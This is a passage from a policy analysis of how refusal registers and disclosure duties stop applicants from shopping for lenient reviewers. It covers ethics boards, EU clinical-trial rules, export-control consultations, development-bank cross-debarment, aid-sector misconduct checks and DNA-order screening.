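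The investigators sent the study plan to three independent boards. None of them questioned the researcher's forged documents, but they judged the study very differently.

| Board | Response during the review | Opinion of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for a simpler consent form, then approved the study by seven votes to none | "Probably very safe" |
| 2 | Asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned | "Awful" and a "piece of junk" |
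| 3 | Asked for a diagram of the surgical cuts and raised questions about timing and locations | "The riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

The first board accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, so it decided that the device needed no further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The board also never saw evidence that the animal tests had taken place. The board had previously approved studies for major drug companies, and more than 70 research organisations had named it in the formal commitments they must make before receiving federal research money.

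The other two boards sent such detailed comments that the investigators could not answer them, and GAO withdrew the study before either board reviewed it further. In later interviews, the second board's manager said she had worried that the device could cause life-threatening infection, and a member of the third said his board had voted unanimously to reject the study. Someone at the second board asked the investigators, "Did somebody else approve it?"

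GAO also tested the oversight system by setting up a fake review board, with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked the board to approve an extra site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. HHS registered the board and then accepted the fake device company's application naming it as reviewer, which allowed the company to apply for federal research money. Three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 applications naming a reviewer each month, and did not check whether the information was true. GAO could have used its own board to approve its own device, and an applicant who can do that does not need to look for a lenient board.

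Coast IRB, the Colorado board that approved the study, received a warning letter from the FDA in April 2009. It at first promised sweeping reforms but soon decided to close.

The test shows that boards can disagree completely about the same dangerous study, and that one lenient board would have been enough for it to go ahead. It doesn't show how often this happens, partly because the investigators deliberately chose boards that asked for little initial paperwork. Erica Heath, who ran another independent board, said they had picked the industry's "low-hanging fruit" and that two of the three had still not approved the study. Even if the three boards had been chosen at random, one approval would be statistically compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

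GAO did not test a duty to disclose, and Kutz does not report whether any of the boards asked about other reviews. If the first board had known what worried the other two, it might well have asked for the animal results. But an applicant willing to forge a medical licence would also lie about earlier refusals. A duty to disclose works best on sponsors who would leave out an awkward fact but would not lie outright. To catch those who would lie, a board needs another source to check, such as the FDA's database, which was available to the first board.

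A disclosure rule does nothing to stop applicants from going to the most lenient board first, and some who do this have no refusal to disclose. Suppose one board in five would approve a dangerous study and the other four would refuse. A sponsor that tries them in random order will get at least one refusal before the approval four times in five, but a sponsor that already knows which board is lenient can go there first and get none. The Inspector General's report used "IRB shopping" for this kind of choice too.

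### The European rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires sponsors of clinical trials to disclose earlier applications. The cover letter for a resubmitted trial must give the number of the earlier application, highlight what has changed and, where applicable, explain how the sponsor has dealt with any unresolved issues. A much vaguer rule requires every application to refer to previous applications "where appropriate".

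Article 13 of the European Union regulation allows a sponsor to resubmit a refused trial to any member state as a new application. The article also covers withdrawn applications, which matters because a sponsor who expects a refusal can withdraw at any time before the decision. A rule limited to formal refusals would have missed GAO's withdrawal from two of its three boards.

Sponsors apply through a shared portal, the Clinical Trials Information System, which has been compulsory for new trials since January 2023. A single application can cover up to 30 European countries, according to EMA, the EU's medicines agency, but each country still makes its own decision. The earlier application should be in the same system, so an assessor who has its number doesn't have to rely entirely on the sponsor's account of what happened.

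The portal also limits when a sponsor can resubmit a trial. The European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025) explains that a sponsor can do so only if the trial has failed in every country concerned, whether through refusal, withdrawal or expiry. If one country refuses and another approves, the trial can go ahead in the country that approved it. The sponsor can later ask to add the other country to the existing trial, for example after fixing the problem that led to the refusal, which keeps the history in one file.

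The system still has gaps. A refusal in the United States, for example, would not appear as an earlier application in the European portal. It may also be unclear when a revised trial counts as a resubmission. The Commission considers that changing the main objective of an approved trial creates a new trial, so a sponsor who made such a change after a refusal might argue that its new application was not a resubmission. The broader duty to mention previous applications could cover this case, but only if the sponsor thinks mentioning them is "appropriate".

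Refusals appear to be rare. According to *The Great Shift in EU Clinical Trials* (rainbiochem, 2025), a blog post summarising an official report, regulators approved 8,521 of the 8,661 clinical trial applications they decided through the EU portal. They refused the other 140, or 1.6%. About 1,200 more applications never reached a decision because they were incomplete, outside the scope of the law or withdrawn. Counting these as failures would raise the share not approved to about 14%. The share of trials that regulators had serious doubts about probably lies between the two figures.

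Because regulators refuse so few applications, requiring sponsors to disclose refusals should add little work. RAPS's *EU makes progress toward 2030 clinical trial goals* reports that sponsors submitted 208 new applications a month in the first quarter of 2026. If the refusal rate has stayed the same, regulators refuse three or four of these. These figures don't show how many refused trials were resubmitted, or whether the second set of assessors acted on what they learned, so the European rule is better evidence that disclosure is practical than that it prevents harm.

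The rules may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which the law firm Sidley (2025) describes as a major overhaul of the clinical trials regulation. The Act's aims include simplifying regulation, making the industry more competitive, and maintaining high safety and ethical standards, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). One motive is the fall in Europe's share of the world's clinical trials, from 18% in 2013 to 9% in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026).

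Sidley did not expect the law to pass before the end of 2026, and health ministers held only a first debate on it in June, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) shows that the proposal would also amend the regulation's annexes, which contain the disclosure rules, so the wording of those rules could still change.

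### A question on the grant form

A funder that asks applicants only about current and pending funding will not learn of earlier refusals. It has to ask directly whether anyone has turned down this project or a substantially similar one, and what reasons they gave. As under the European rule, it should also ask about applications withdrawn after critical comments, and about what has changed since.

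Applicants who disclose an earlier refusal may not know the real reason for it, because a funder that feared harm may have sent a polite letter about limited money. A refusal without a reason is only weak evidence of harm, so the form could also ask for permission to contact the earlier funder. The new funder could then hear the reasons first-hand and check the applicant's account.

Concealment would make applicants' answers less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, the first funder refused 720 and flagged 78 of them, 60 of which were harmful. Suppose it tells applicants about the flags, and half of those with flagged harmful projects hide the flag from the next funder while everyone else is honest. Among refused projects with no reported flag, the harmful share rises from under 5% to about 9%. Disclosed flags remain useful, since more than 60% of the projects with them are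 harmful, but an applicant's report of no flag becomes weaker evidence that a project is safe.

A funder could discourage applicants from hiding earlier refusals by reserving the right to cancel a grant if the applicant gave a false answer. This works only if the funder can find out that the answer was false, a difficulty the FDA also faced in 2002. An applicant's answer is easiest to check when the funder that refused keeps a record that others can consult.

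## Shared registers of refusals

Governments that license exports keep shared records of the licences they refuse. A company usually needs a licence to sell weapons abroad, and often needs one for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Licensing officials don't fund the sales they approve, but they face a similar problem to funders, because a buyer whose order is blocked by one country can look for a seller in another.

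Other countries can learn more from a refused licence than other funders can from a refused grant. Funders reject some harmless projects because they run out of money. Licensing offices have no fixed budget to share out and refuse sales mainly because they expect harm, so nearly every entry in their registers marks a sale that was expected to cause harm.

### The Australia Group's rule

The Australia Group is an informal group of 42 states and the EU that coordinates export controls on items useful for making chemical and biological weapons. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) traces it to a United Nations investigation of alleged chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that chemicals, equipment and materials for the weapons had come from several Western states. Since 1985 its members have agreed common lists of items that need an export licence. The lists now include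 chemicals, laboratory and factory equipment, pathogens and toxins.

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) contain a no-undercut rule. Suppose a company in country A applies to sell a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, to a laboratory abroad. Country A suspects the laboratory has links to a weapons programme, so it refuses the licence and notifies the other members. If a company in country B later applies to sell a similar fermenter to the same laboratory, country B must consult country A, which can explain its concerns, before granting a licence. Country B then makes its own decision, because the guidelines leave every transfer to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the government concerned.

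Country B has to consult only if it wants to approve the sale. Refusing without consulting anyone is easier for a busy official, and could start an information cascade.

The duty applies when the second request is "essentially identical" to the first. For chemicals and biological agents, that means the same chemical or agent. For equipment, it means the same or similar specifications and performance, with the same consignee (the recipient of the shipment). The wording leaves some doubt about whether the consignee must also be the same for chemicals and agents. Members presumably require this, because otherwise one refusal to sell a common industrial chemical would oblige every other member to consult before selling it to anyone.

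A refusal stays in effect until it expires or the issuing country rescinds it. The published guidelines do not specify how long a refusal lasts.

The no-undercut rule also exempts refusals under catch-all controls, although the guidelines encourage members to share them. These controls, which every member must have, allow it to require a licence for any item, listed or not, if it tells the exporter that the item may be for use in chemical or biological weapons. The exemption makes the rule easier to apply, since officials know in advance which goods to check against the register. But it leaves out new technologies that the group has not yet listed, and these may be the cases in which a second country most needs to hear about the first one's concerns.

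### The European Union's rules

The EU's arms rule is more demanding. The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), which is legally binding, requires member states to assess each arms sale against eight criteria, including the risks of internal repression, regional conflict and diversion to another user. A country that refuses a licence must send the other members the details and an explanation. For three years, any member that wants to license an essentially identical sale must first consult the country that refused it. If it still decides to approve the sale, it must explain its reasoning to that country in detail.

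The table compares the two rules, giving the EU rule as the Council adopted it in 2008. The Council has since amended the Common Position, including in April 2025.

| | Australia Group | EU arms rule |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Listed chemical and biological items | Listed military items, and dual-use items for military or security forces |
| What counts as the same request | The same chemical or agent, or similar equipment for the same consignee | An "essentially identical transaction", without a definition |
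| How long a refusal counts | Until it expires or the refusing country rescinds it | Three years |
| Duty before approving | Consult the refusing country | Consult the refusing country |
| Duty after approving | None in the published rule | Explain the decision to the refusing country |

Having to explain an approval in writing makes it harder for a country to ignore another country's concerns. A country that refuses must also put its reasons in writing and circulate them with the refusal.

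The EU rule defines refusal broadly. Depending on national procedures, it can include denying a company permission to start negotiations or giving a negative answer to a formal first enquiry about an order. A register limited to formal decisions on complete applications would miss these cases.

Member states must keep refusals and consultations confidential and must not use them for commercial advantage. The ban on commercial use is important because other countries can learn from a refusal that a buyer wants a certain weapon and has not yet found a seller. Without the ban, a government could pass the lead to its own arms industry.

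Officials share arms refusals and consult each other through an online system. A separate EU platform, the Dual-Use e-System, handles refusals and other licensing information for dual-use items. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) also describes a secure tool for Northern Ireland, where EU dual-use rules still apply despite Brexit. British officials can use it to look up EU countries' refusals of essentially identical sales and consult the country concerned.

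### How often countries refuse and consult

EU countries reported 487 refusals of dual-use exports in 2024, worth about €0.2 billion. The European Commission counted 133,470 authorisations and notifications that year, or about 274 for every refusal. This ratio understates how common refusals are, because nearly 113,000 of the 133,470 came under general authorisations, which let any exporter that meets set conditions ship certain goods to certain destinations. Exporters used the EU-wide general authorisations almost entirely for ten destinations, including the United States, Japan and Norway.

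Individual licences, which cover one exporter and one recipient, are a better comparison. EU countries granted 18,549 of these in 2024, or about 38 for each refusal, although some refusals may have concerned broader licences. For cyber-surveillance items, which the Commission counts separately, there were 293 authorisations and 13 refusals, or about 23 to one.

Consultations are much rarer. The Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports lists 35 consultations across the EU in 2024, about three a month. Germany received 12 requests, the Netherlands 6 and France 5, so refusals by these three countries led to about two-thirds of the consultations. Italy started eight consultations, more than any other country, but received no requests. The proposed sales involved 17 destinations, most often the United Arab Emirates (five), Georgia (four) and Türkiye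 (four).

Judging by these figures, consultation need not be a heavy burden. Critics of the FDA's plan to make sponsors disclose earlier ethics reviews feared it would create too much paperwork. Under the EU arms rule, every member receives notice of each refusal, but a country needs to consult the one that refused only if it receives a matching request and is inclined to approve it.

### Does the rule stop undercutting?

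The Council's tables sort consultations by country and destination but not by outcome, so they do not show how often a country approved a sale after consulting the country that had refused it. The governments involved know, because the approving country must tell the one that refused. The Council could therefore publish a yearly total of these approvals without naming any buyer or seller.

Even that total would be hard to interpret. If the second country approves the sale, it may have undercut a sound refusal or corrected a mistaken one. If it refuses, it might have refused even without the consultation. A better test would be to have officials record a provisional decision before they contact the other country, then count how often they change their minds. Recording the decision first would also help keep the second country's judgement independent.

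The number of refusals is also a poor measure of how strict a country is. The Council of the European Union notes that arms companies generally know the restrictions and usually don't apply for licences they expect governments to refuse. Some buyers may likewise give up after one refusal because they expect other members to hear of it, in which case the register would prevent sales without any consultation. Others may buy from a country that does not take part, and the register would then appear just as successful without having prevented the sale.

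The rule may also make the first country more willing to refuse a sale. Refusing costs the country's industry money, and its government may be reluctant to refuse if it expects a neighbour to take the order. A promise from the neighbour to consult first makes refusing less costly. If the rule's main benefit is that governments refuse sales they would otherwise have approved, it can't be measured by counting consultations.

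Some exporters never ask for approval, and a register can't help officials stop those sales. EU countries reported 270 breaches of dual-use export rules in 2024, up from 192 in 2023, according to the European Commission. The increase could reflect better detection or more offences.

Brockmann describes the Australia Group as a cornerstone of efforts to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons. This judgement covers the group's work as a whole, including its control lists and its meetings on illegal procurement, and does not measure the effect of the no-undercut rule. The published record shows that states can run a refusal register for many years with a modest burden of consultations, but it is unknown whether this reduces the number of dangerous sales.

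### Secrecy, interpretation and outside suppliers

The Australia Group keeps the refusals its members share strictly confidential. This is reasonable, since the records contain commercial information and assessments of who may be seeking weapons. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a laboratory that has trouble buying equipment may not know what one government has told the others about it.

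Confidentiality has also damaged the Australia Group's reputation. Brockmann reports that outsiders have seen it as a secret, exclusive and cartel-like body that makes rules for countries with no say in them. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions proposed by China on the peaceful use of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states understood them as criticism of export control groups for denying other countries the benefits of scientific cooperation. Every member of the Australia Group voted against the resolutions or abstained. Kazakhstan, the only non-member formally committed to the group's guidelines, voted for all three.

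Members also interpret common rules differently. For example, Brockmann notes that countries disagree about how export controls apply to software and technical information that companies store or share through cloud computing. The Australia Group publishes little guidance that could settle such questions. In 2024, national officials in the EU and the Commission discussed the meaning of "exporter", among other issues.

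The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025) gives licensing officials advice meant to make their decisions more consistent, but it is not legally binding. A policy brief from the think tank FEPS (2025) finds that the latest review of the arms rules exposed obstacles to common standards even for trade inside the EU. Countries that interpret the same criterion differently may discover their disagreement through consultation without resolving it.

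A no-undercut rule's most basic weakness is that it binds only those who join. Russia has never belonged to the Australia Group, and only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Some non-members, such as Singapore and the Philippines, have adopted the group's control lists, which show officials which goods to check but not which buyers other countries have refused. Even Kazakhstan's commitment covers only the guidelines and lists, because the no-undercut rule is in separate provisions for members.

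Expanding the membership is risky because every new member gains access to confidential refusals. The Australia Group admits a country only if all existing members agree. Applicants must have effective export controls, a system for notifying refusals and channels for expert discussion, and they must be willing to keep shared information confidential. These conditions protect the register, but they tend to keep out countries with weak controls, where a refused buyer is most likely to succeed.

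The EU shares information with some non-members. Norway has exchanged information with it on arms exports since 2012, and the tool for Northern Ireland gives British officials access to dual-use refusals even though the United Kingdom is not a member. A register can therefore have partners with limited access as well as full members.

### Refused DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA face the same problem. They manufacture genetic sequences that customers send them. Some sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many companies check both the sequence and the customer before accepting an order. A customer refused by one company can try another, which may not know about the refusal.

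US government guidance from 2023 recommends that DNA synthesis companies report suspicious orders to the FBI. A report may lead to an investigation, but it does not itself warn the next company the customer approaches. In July 2025 a White House plan called on government and industry to develop a way for these companies to share data that would help them screen for potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Such a system would be close to a register of refusals.

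The companies would have to separate harm flags from other refusals. If a shared record did not distinguish a dangerous sequence from incomplete paperwork, a small laboratory that filled in a form badly could have trouble buying DNA anywhere.

Companies would also find it harder than export officials to recognise a repeated order. A customer could change a few letters of the sequence, divide it among several suppliers or have a colleague place the order. Searching for exact matches would catch only careless or honest customers. Searching for similar sequences would catch more customers but produce more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.

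Sharing the sequence itself could reveal a customer's trade secret or spread dangerous information. Companies could instead start by sharing the customer's identity, the general type of concern and the name of someone to contact. They would also need a rule like the EU's ban on using refusals for commercial advantage, since they compete for the same customers.

### What a register needs

Members of a register must first agree on which risks to look for. The EU's dual-use list contains more than 1,800 items, which makes checking fairly mechanical, but such lists can fall behind technology. The Australia Group meets only once or twice a year and changes its lists by consensus. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU list that the international groups had been too slow to add to theirs.

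The EU arms rule combines a list of goods with eight criteria that describe kinds of harm. A country that refuses an arms licence reports which criteria it relied on. A similar code would be useful in any refusal register, because it would show whether a member refused because it feared harm, and what kind, without revealing sensitive details. Such criteria also suit research proposals better than a list of goods does, since two projects may carry the same risk without using any of the same equipment.

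The test for whether a new request matches a refused one has to be wide enough to catch a disguised repeat. A refused buyer can get around a test based on the recipient's name by using a front company, or one based on the exact item by asking for a slightly different model. This is why the Australia Group's definition includes equipment with similar specifications. A wider test leads to more consultations about unrelated requests, but the EU's figures suggest that member states could handle them. If a wider test had produced ten times as many arms consultations in 2024, each of the 27 member states would have started about 13 on average. Germany answered 12 that year under the existing test, although it would have had to answer about 120 if its share had stayed the same.

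A match is of little use unless someone can explain the original decision. Each entry therefore needs to name an office to contact and give the reasons in writing, in case the official who made the decision has left. Members also need a deadline for replies, because a contact who never answers could otherwise hold up a sound project without having to justify a refusal.

An expiry date stops an old concern from counting against an applicant forever, but a copied refusal can extend the concern past that date. Suppose country A refuses a sale in January 2024 under the EU's three-year rule. In December 2026 country B receives a matching request, consults country A and refuses out of deference, without any evidence of its own. Country B's refusal starts a new three-year period, so country C must still consult about the sale in late 2029, when the only evidence against it is almost six years old.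 To avoid this, a refusal made out of deference should expire on the same date as the one it follows.

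## Shared exclusion lists in aid

Development banks pay for projects such as roads, power lines and health services, which governments hire companies to carry out. If a company cheats, the bank can exclude it from every contract the bank funds, a penalty the banks call debarment. For example, the World Bank excluded Webmasters Kenya and its founder until June 2031 over a proposal for a project in Somalia (Ncube, 2026, *World Bank Bars Kenya's eCitizen Builder Over a Somalia Contract*).

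A refused export licence blocks one sale, and the same buyer may succeed with its next order. An exclusion names a company or person and covers everything they might bid for, so Webmasters Kenya can't win a World Bank contract in any country. An exclusion also follows an investigation that finds misconduct, and the accused can usually contest the finding. An export licence may be refused because of a concern alone, and the applicant may never learn the reason.

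An exclusion is stronger evidence than a refusal, but it concerns a party's conduct, not the danger of its plans. A shared list can stop a fraudster from moving to a new funder, but it doesn't stop an honest scientist whose project could start an epidemic unless the scientist also breaks a funder's rules. US officials excluded the research group EcoHealth Alliance from federal funding after concluding that it had broken such rules.

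### The 2010 agreement

Before 2010, a company that one development bank had excluded could usually keep working for the others. *Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions Among Multilateral Development Banks* (2010), a paper that the World Bank's managers wrote for its board, explains why the banks decided against a joint board to hear every case. They did not want to give up control of their own decisions and worried about the effect on their legal immunities. They chose cross-debarment instead, in which each bank enforces the others' exclusions.

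Five banks signed the agreement in April 2010: the World Bank, the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). It took effect for the last of them in July 2012, according to Fromageau's *Cross Debarment* (2016).

Each bank still investigates its own projects. Few complaints to the World Bank lead to a case, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bank's annual report. In the year to June 2025, the bank's investigators received 4,268 complaints, considered 371 actionable, opened 65 investigations of outside parties and submitted 19 cases for sanctions. They also negotiated settlements.

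The investigators cannot exclude anyone themselves, because the agreement requires each bank to leave that decision to a separate authority. The accused must receive notice of the allegations and a chance to respond, and the evidence must show that misconduct is more likely than not. At the World Bank, a Suspension and Debarment Officer reviews the evidence and recommends a penalty. The accused can send the officer a written explanation and appeal to the Sanctions Board, whose members are judges from outside the bank.

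The explanations seldom change the result. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion Fiscal Year 2025* counts 195 since 2007, of which 151 made no difference, 40 led to a lighter recommended penalty and 4 ended the case. Most parties never reach the board. Of the 850 parties the bank penalised over public-sector projects in that period, 425 did not contest the officer's decision, 263 settled and 162 went before the board.

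After the bank excludes a party, it sends the other four a written notice with the party's name, the type of misconduct and the terms of the exclusion. The others must enforce the exclusion "as soon as practicable" if it meets six conditions. Fromageau and *Cross-Debarment* (2021), a guide by the law firm Templars, both set out these conditions. The table adds the reasons for the conditions, mostly from the World Bank's board paper.

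| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The bank found fraud, corruption, coercion or collusion | All five banks define these in the same way |
| The decision is public | Publication deters others and informs the officials who award contracts |
| The initial exclusion is longer than one year | Exclusion by all five banks could be too harsh for lesser offences |
| The bank decided after the agreement took effect for it | Companies should have fair warning of a heavier penalty |
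| The bank decided within ten years of the misconduct | The World Bank already had a ten-year limit |
| The bank made its own finding and did not simply adopt a decision by a national authority or another international body | The other banks can trust only procedures that meet the agreement's standards |

Sources differ on the threshold in the third condition. The World Bank's *Marking the 15th anniversary of the Multilateral Development Banks Cross-Debarment Agreement* gives it as "one year or more", but the board paper and Templars both say that the period must exceed one year. The difference matters for the shortest exclusions. Mayer Brown's *Multilateral Development Bank Sanctions* (2025) describes a Vietnamese timber company, Thi Son, that the World Bank excluded for at least one year because it refused to hand over documents. Under the 2010 conditions, the other banks need not exclude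 the company too, because the minimum period does not exceed a year and obstruction is not one of the four kinds of misconduct.

The receiving banks check the conditions but do not reopen the case. The World Bank's managers explain that the banks rejected a second review because it would be slow and expensive, and because different banks might reach different conclusions from the same facts. An excluded company could then sue the strictest bank.

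A bank can opt out of enforcing a particular exclusion if enforcing it would conflict with the bank's "legal or other institutional considerations". It must notify the other banks in writing but need not give a reason, and its choice does not affect whether they enforce the exclusion. The World Bank wanted this clause partly to protect a programme in which companies confess to past misconduct in exchange for confidentiality and no exclusion. If another bank then excluded such a company, the World Bank would have to break its promise or explain why it wasn't enforcing the exclusion. Fromageau reports that no bank had used the clause by 2016.

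The bank that made the original decision also decides when the exclusion ends, so other banks' copies cannot outlast it, whereas copied refusals under the EU's export rules can outlast the original. The usual exclusion has a minimum length but no fixed end, and the company must also show that it has reformed before it is released. Mayer Brown reports that the World Bank's compliance office dealt with 101 sanctioned parties in the year to June 2025 and released 18. One of the 18, a state-owned road company in East Asia and the Pacific, had been under sanction for more than a decade.

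### How much the banks use it

In the year to June 2025, the World Bank excluded 28 companies and people for misconduct in its own projects. The minimum exclusion periods ranged from 15 months to five years and five months. Another four parties stayed eligible on condition that they reformed. Over the same year, the bank notified the other banks of 26 exclusions and recognised 20 of theirs.

Of the 20 entries from the other four banks, the Inter-American Development Bank supplied 16, the EBRD three, the Asian Development Bank one and the African Development Bank none. Seven of the 20 were for two people and five companies that the Inter-American bank had excluded for 11 years for corruption.

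A single case can produce even more entries than that. In April 2013 the World Bank excluded the Canadian construction firm SNC-Lavalin and 196 of its affiliates for ten years over misconduct connected to projects in Bangladesh and Cambodia, including a conspiracy to pay bribes. The other four banks all enforced the exclusion, so one decision led to 788 enforcements. Fromageau counts 1,167 enforcements across all banks that year, and about 2,300 from 2010 to 2015. The World Bank's total for the agreement's first 15 years, more than 1,500, is smaller because it counts each excluded party once, however many banks enforced the exclusion.

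Many exclusions still apply only at the bank that imposed them. In 2024 the Asian Development Bank penalised 10 firms and 3 people and extended the penalties to 529 affiliated firms, but it submitted only one firm and 227 affiliates to the other banks. Some of the penalties may have been too short to qualify or may not have involved exclusion. Others may have been ineligible because the bank did not publish them. Fromageau found that this was true of most of its exclusions.

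Over the ten years to June 2025, the World Bank's Sanctions Board took an average of 5.9 months to collect submissions in contested cases and another 4.3 months to issue a decision. Cases with a hearing took a little over 11 months in total. These averages leave out the investigation and the officer's review, which come before the appeal, so the full time from complaint to exclusion is longer.

### Effects on companies and on misconduct

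The published figures on cross-debarment count decisions and do not measure whether misconduct fell. The World Bank's anniversary article credits the agreement with making projects safer and deterring fraud, but gives no measurement of either. Fromageau calls the impact "difficult to measure" and, as a judgement rather than a finding, "without a doubt significant".

In theory, cross-debarment should deter bribery. Suppose a bribe would bring a company $1 million, the chance of getting caught is 15%, and exclusion by one bank would cost the company $2 million in lost profit. The expected penalty is 15% of $2 million, or $300,000, so the bribe pays. If the company earns as much from each of the five banks, cross-debarment raises the expected penalty to $1.5 million and the bribe no longer pays. A company that works for only one of the banks has no more to lose than before, so the agreement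 should deter international contractors more than local ones.

The best evidence on how exclusion affects companies comes from Szerman's *The employee costs of corporate debarment in public procurement* (2023), which examines a Brazilian law that took effect in 2014. The law set stricter penalties for corrupt companies and required public offices to record exclusions in a federal database. Companies on the list cut many jobs and became more likely to leave the formal economy. Their workers' annual earnings also fell, though many of these workers presumably had no part in the corruption. Lost government contracts drove these effects, so the list did cut companies off from public money.

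The Brazilian results do not show whether companies became more honest. Szerman cites only two sources on that question, and neither tests the development banks' lists. Auriol and Søreide argue theoretically that exclusion curbs corruption under certain conditions, and Cerrone and colleagues study how it reduces collusion in procurement auctions.

The one-year threshold might allow a direct test of the agreement. Researchers could compare companies that a bank excluded for exactly 12 months, which can still work for the other banks, with companies it excluded for 15 months, which cannot. If contracts from the other banks fell sharply for only the second group, the agreement would be working as intended. Later findings against each group would provide some evidence on conduct. However, the groups would differ in other ways, because the banks know about the threshold and give shorter exclusions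 to companies that cooperate. There would also be few cases, since the World Bank imposed no exclusion shorter than 15 months in the year to June 2025.

### Objections and replies

A company that does almost all its work on bank-funded projects could go out of business if five banks exclude it at once. The World Bank's managers acknowledged this in 2010 and gave it as a reason for the one-year threshold. But the threshold may help large companies more than small ones. According to Fromageau, the banks usually propose a year or less when a company already has a strong compliance programme or when the misconduct was the isolated act of a former employee. A family building firm is unlikely to have a compliance department, and its owner may be the person who submitted a false document. A diversified company can also rely on work from other customers until the exclusion ends.

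The owner of an excluded company might register a new one under another name. The World Bank can extend the exclusion to a company it considers a successor, though that company can contest the decision before the Sanctions Board. The bank also excludes people, who made up 15 of the 48 names it added in the year to June 2025, including exclusions it recognised from other banks. Excluding people makes evasion harder, but an owner could still put a new company in a relative's name, and someone would have to notice the connection.

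The most serious objection is that if one bank wrongly excludes a company, the other four will normally exclude it too without looking at the evidence. This resembles an information cascade, except that the banks have agreed in advance to follow the first decision. Being on five lists is therefore no stronger evidence of misconduct than being on one. The World Bank's public list at least marks the exclusions it has taken from other banks, so readers can avoid counting one finding several times.

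In *What Process is Due*, Madir (2019) argues that the banks' procedures are too weak for penalties with worldwide effects. Unlike courts, the banks do not use formal rules of evidence or allow cross-examination. They also have legal immunity, so an excluded company usually cannot ask a national court to review the decision. (A private funder that kept a similar list would not have this immunity and would need to consider defamation and data protection law.) Madir would keep cross-debarment but recommends better access to evidence, more hearings and more independent decision-makers.

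The banks reply that every member must meet the same minimum standards, and that appeals sometimes succeed. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Integrity in Development Finance* (2025) describes two recent decisions in which the Sanctions Board found the evidence insufficient. The Board makes such decisions before the other banks are notified, which keeps a mistaken exclusion from spreading to them. If the original bank later changes an exclusion, it must notify the others, so a correction can reach them as easily as the original exclusion did.

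Letting any one of five banks exclude a company from all five could also multiply mistakes, as when any member's flag can block a project. The World Bank's managers expected the banks to coordinate, which would limit this risk. If several banks were investigating the same company, they would agree that the one with the strongest case should take it forward. They could still bring separate cases over different misconduct.

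### Warnings before a finding

Because the banks share only completed decisions, a company under investigation by one can keep winning contracts from another. The World Bank can temporarily suspend a party while its case is pending, and did so 18 times in the year to June 2025. However, the agreement does not oblige the other banks to enforce a suspension. The board paper mentions regularly exchanging lists of companies under investigation as a way to check whether a company offering to confess was already being investigated elsewhere.

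Since 2016 the EU has had a more formal system of early warnings, the Early Detection and Exclusion System, which protects the EU budget, including spending on research grants and foreign aid. An official who has grounds to suspect a company or person of fraud, for example after a report from the EU's anti-fraud office, can enter the name in a database that other EU institutions consult. This early-detection entry warns other officials to take more care but does not bar the party from funding. It normally lapses after a year unless the official starts the procedure for an exclusion.

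The EU can also exclude a party before a court has reached a final judgement. The official responsible first refers the case to a central panel, which examines the established facts, gives the party a chance to respond and makes a recommendation. The party can challenge the resulting exclusion in the EU's courts, a protection that Madir finds missing at the development banks. Court review also makes it harder to copy another funder's exclusions. The European Investment Bank, the EU's own development lender, took part in the early talks on cross-debarment but did not sign the agreement, partly because EU courts might review any exclusion it adopted from another bank.

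Aid organisations use a different method for sexual misconduct by staff. Someone who abuses people at one charity may resign and find a job at another. In *International Development Secretary calls on UK aid agencies to share data* (2020), the UK government pointed out that criminal record checks miss many of these cases because the conduct does not meet the threshold for prosecution.

Members of the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, which began in 2019, commit to asking the previous employers of everyone they plan to hire about sexual misconduct, and to answering when other employers ask them, according to the scheme's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The scheme has no central list of names. The standard form has two questions, according to the scheme's *Implementation Data*: whether the employer found that the candidate had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, and whether the candidate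 is currently under investigation for it. A past employer can also reply that it is unable to answer and explain why. The new employer then decides for itself whether to hire the candidate.

More than 380 organisations now use the scheme. The scheme's *Stopping perpetrators of sexual misconduct moving between organisations undetected* reports totals of over 220,000 checks and 677 applications rejected as a result, or about three rejections per thousand checks. The yearly figures, which run to the end of 2023, show 137,203 requests and 385 rejections across about 87,000 recruitments. Past employers did not respond to 13% of the requests.

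These rejections are closer to a measured result than anything the development banks publish, because in each case the information changed a hiring decision. But they do not show how much abuse the scheme prevented. The total includes both candidates with a finding against them and candidates whose past employers gave no usable answer, and the scheme does not publish the two numbers separately. Some rejected candidates may also have found work with employers outside the scheme. The total could also understate the scheme's effect, because people with a record of misconduct may avoid applying to members.

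The scheme has been cheap to coordinate, though its members bear the cost of making and answering the checks. Civil Society, a British news outlet for charities, reported a plan to expand the coordinator's job from one day a week to full time at about £50,000 a year. The scheme recorded no upheld complaints or lawsuits from 2019 to 2023, which matters because fear of lawsuits could keep employers from answering.

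The question about current investigations makes it harder for someone to resign before a finding and start again elsewhere, but a candidate may also lose a job offer over an allegation that the previous employer later rejects. By contrast, a company that the World Bank accuses can appeal to outside judges before the other banks learn of an exclusion.

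## Second screening of dangerous biology

Some funders require a second screening, a separate review of a project's risks, because exclusion lists are not designed to catch dangerous experiments and ordinary grant reviewers may miss them. Those reviewers mainly assess whether the science is good.

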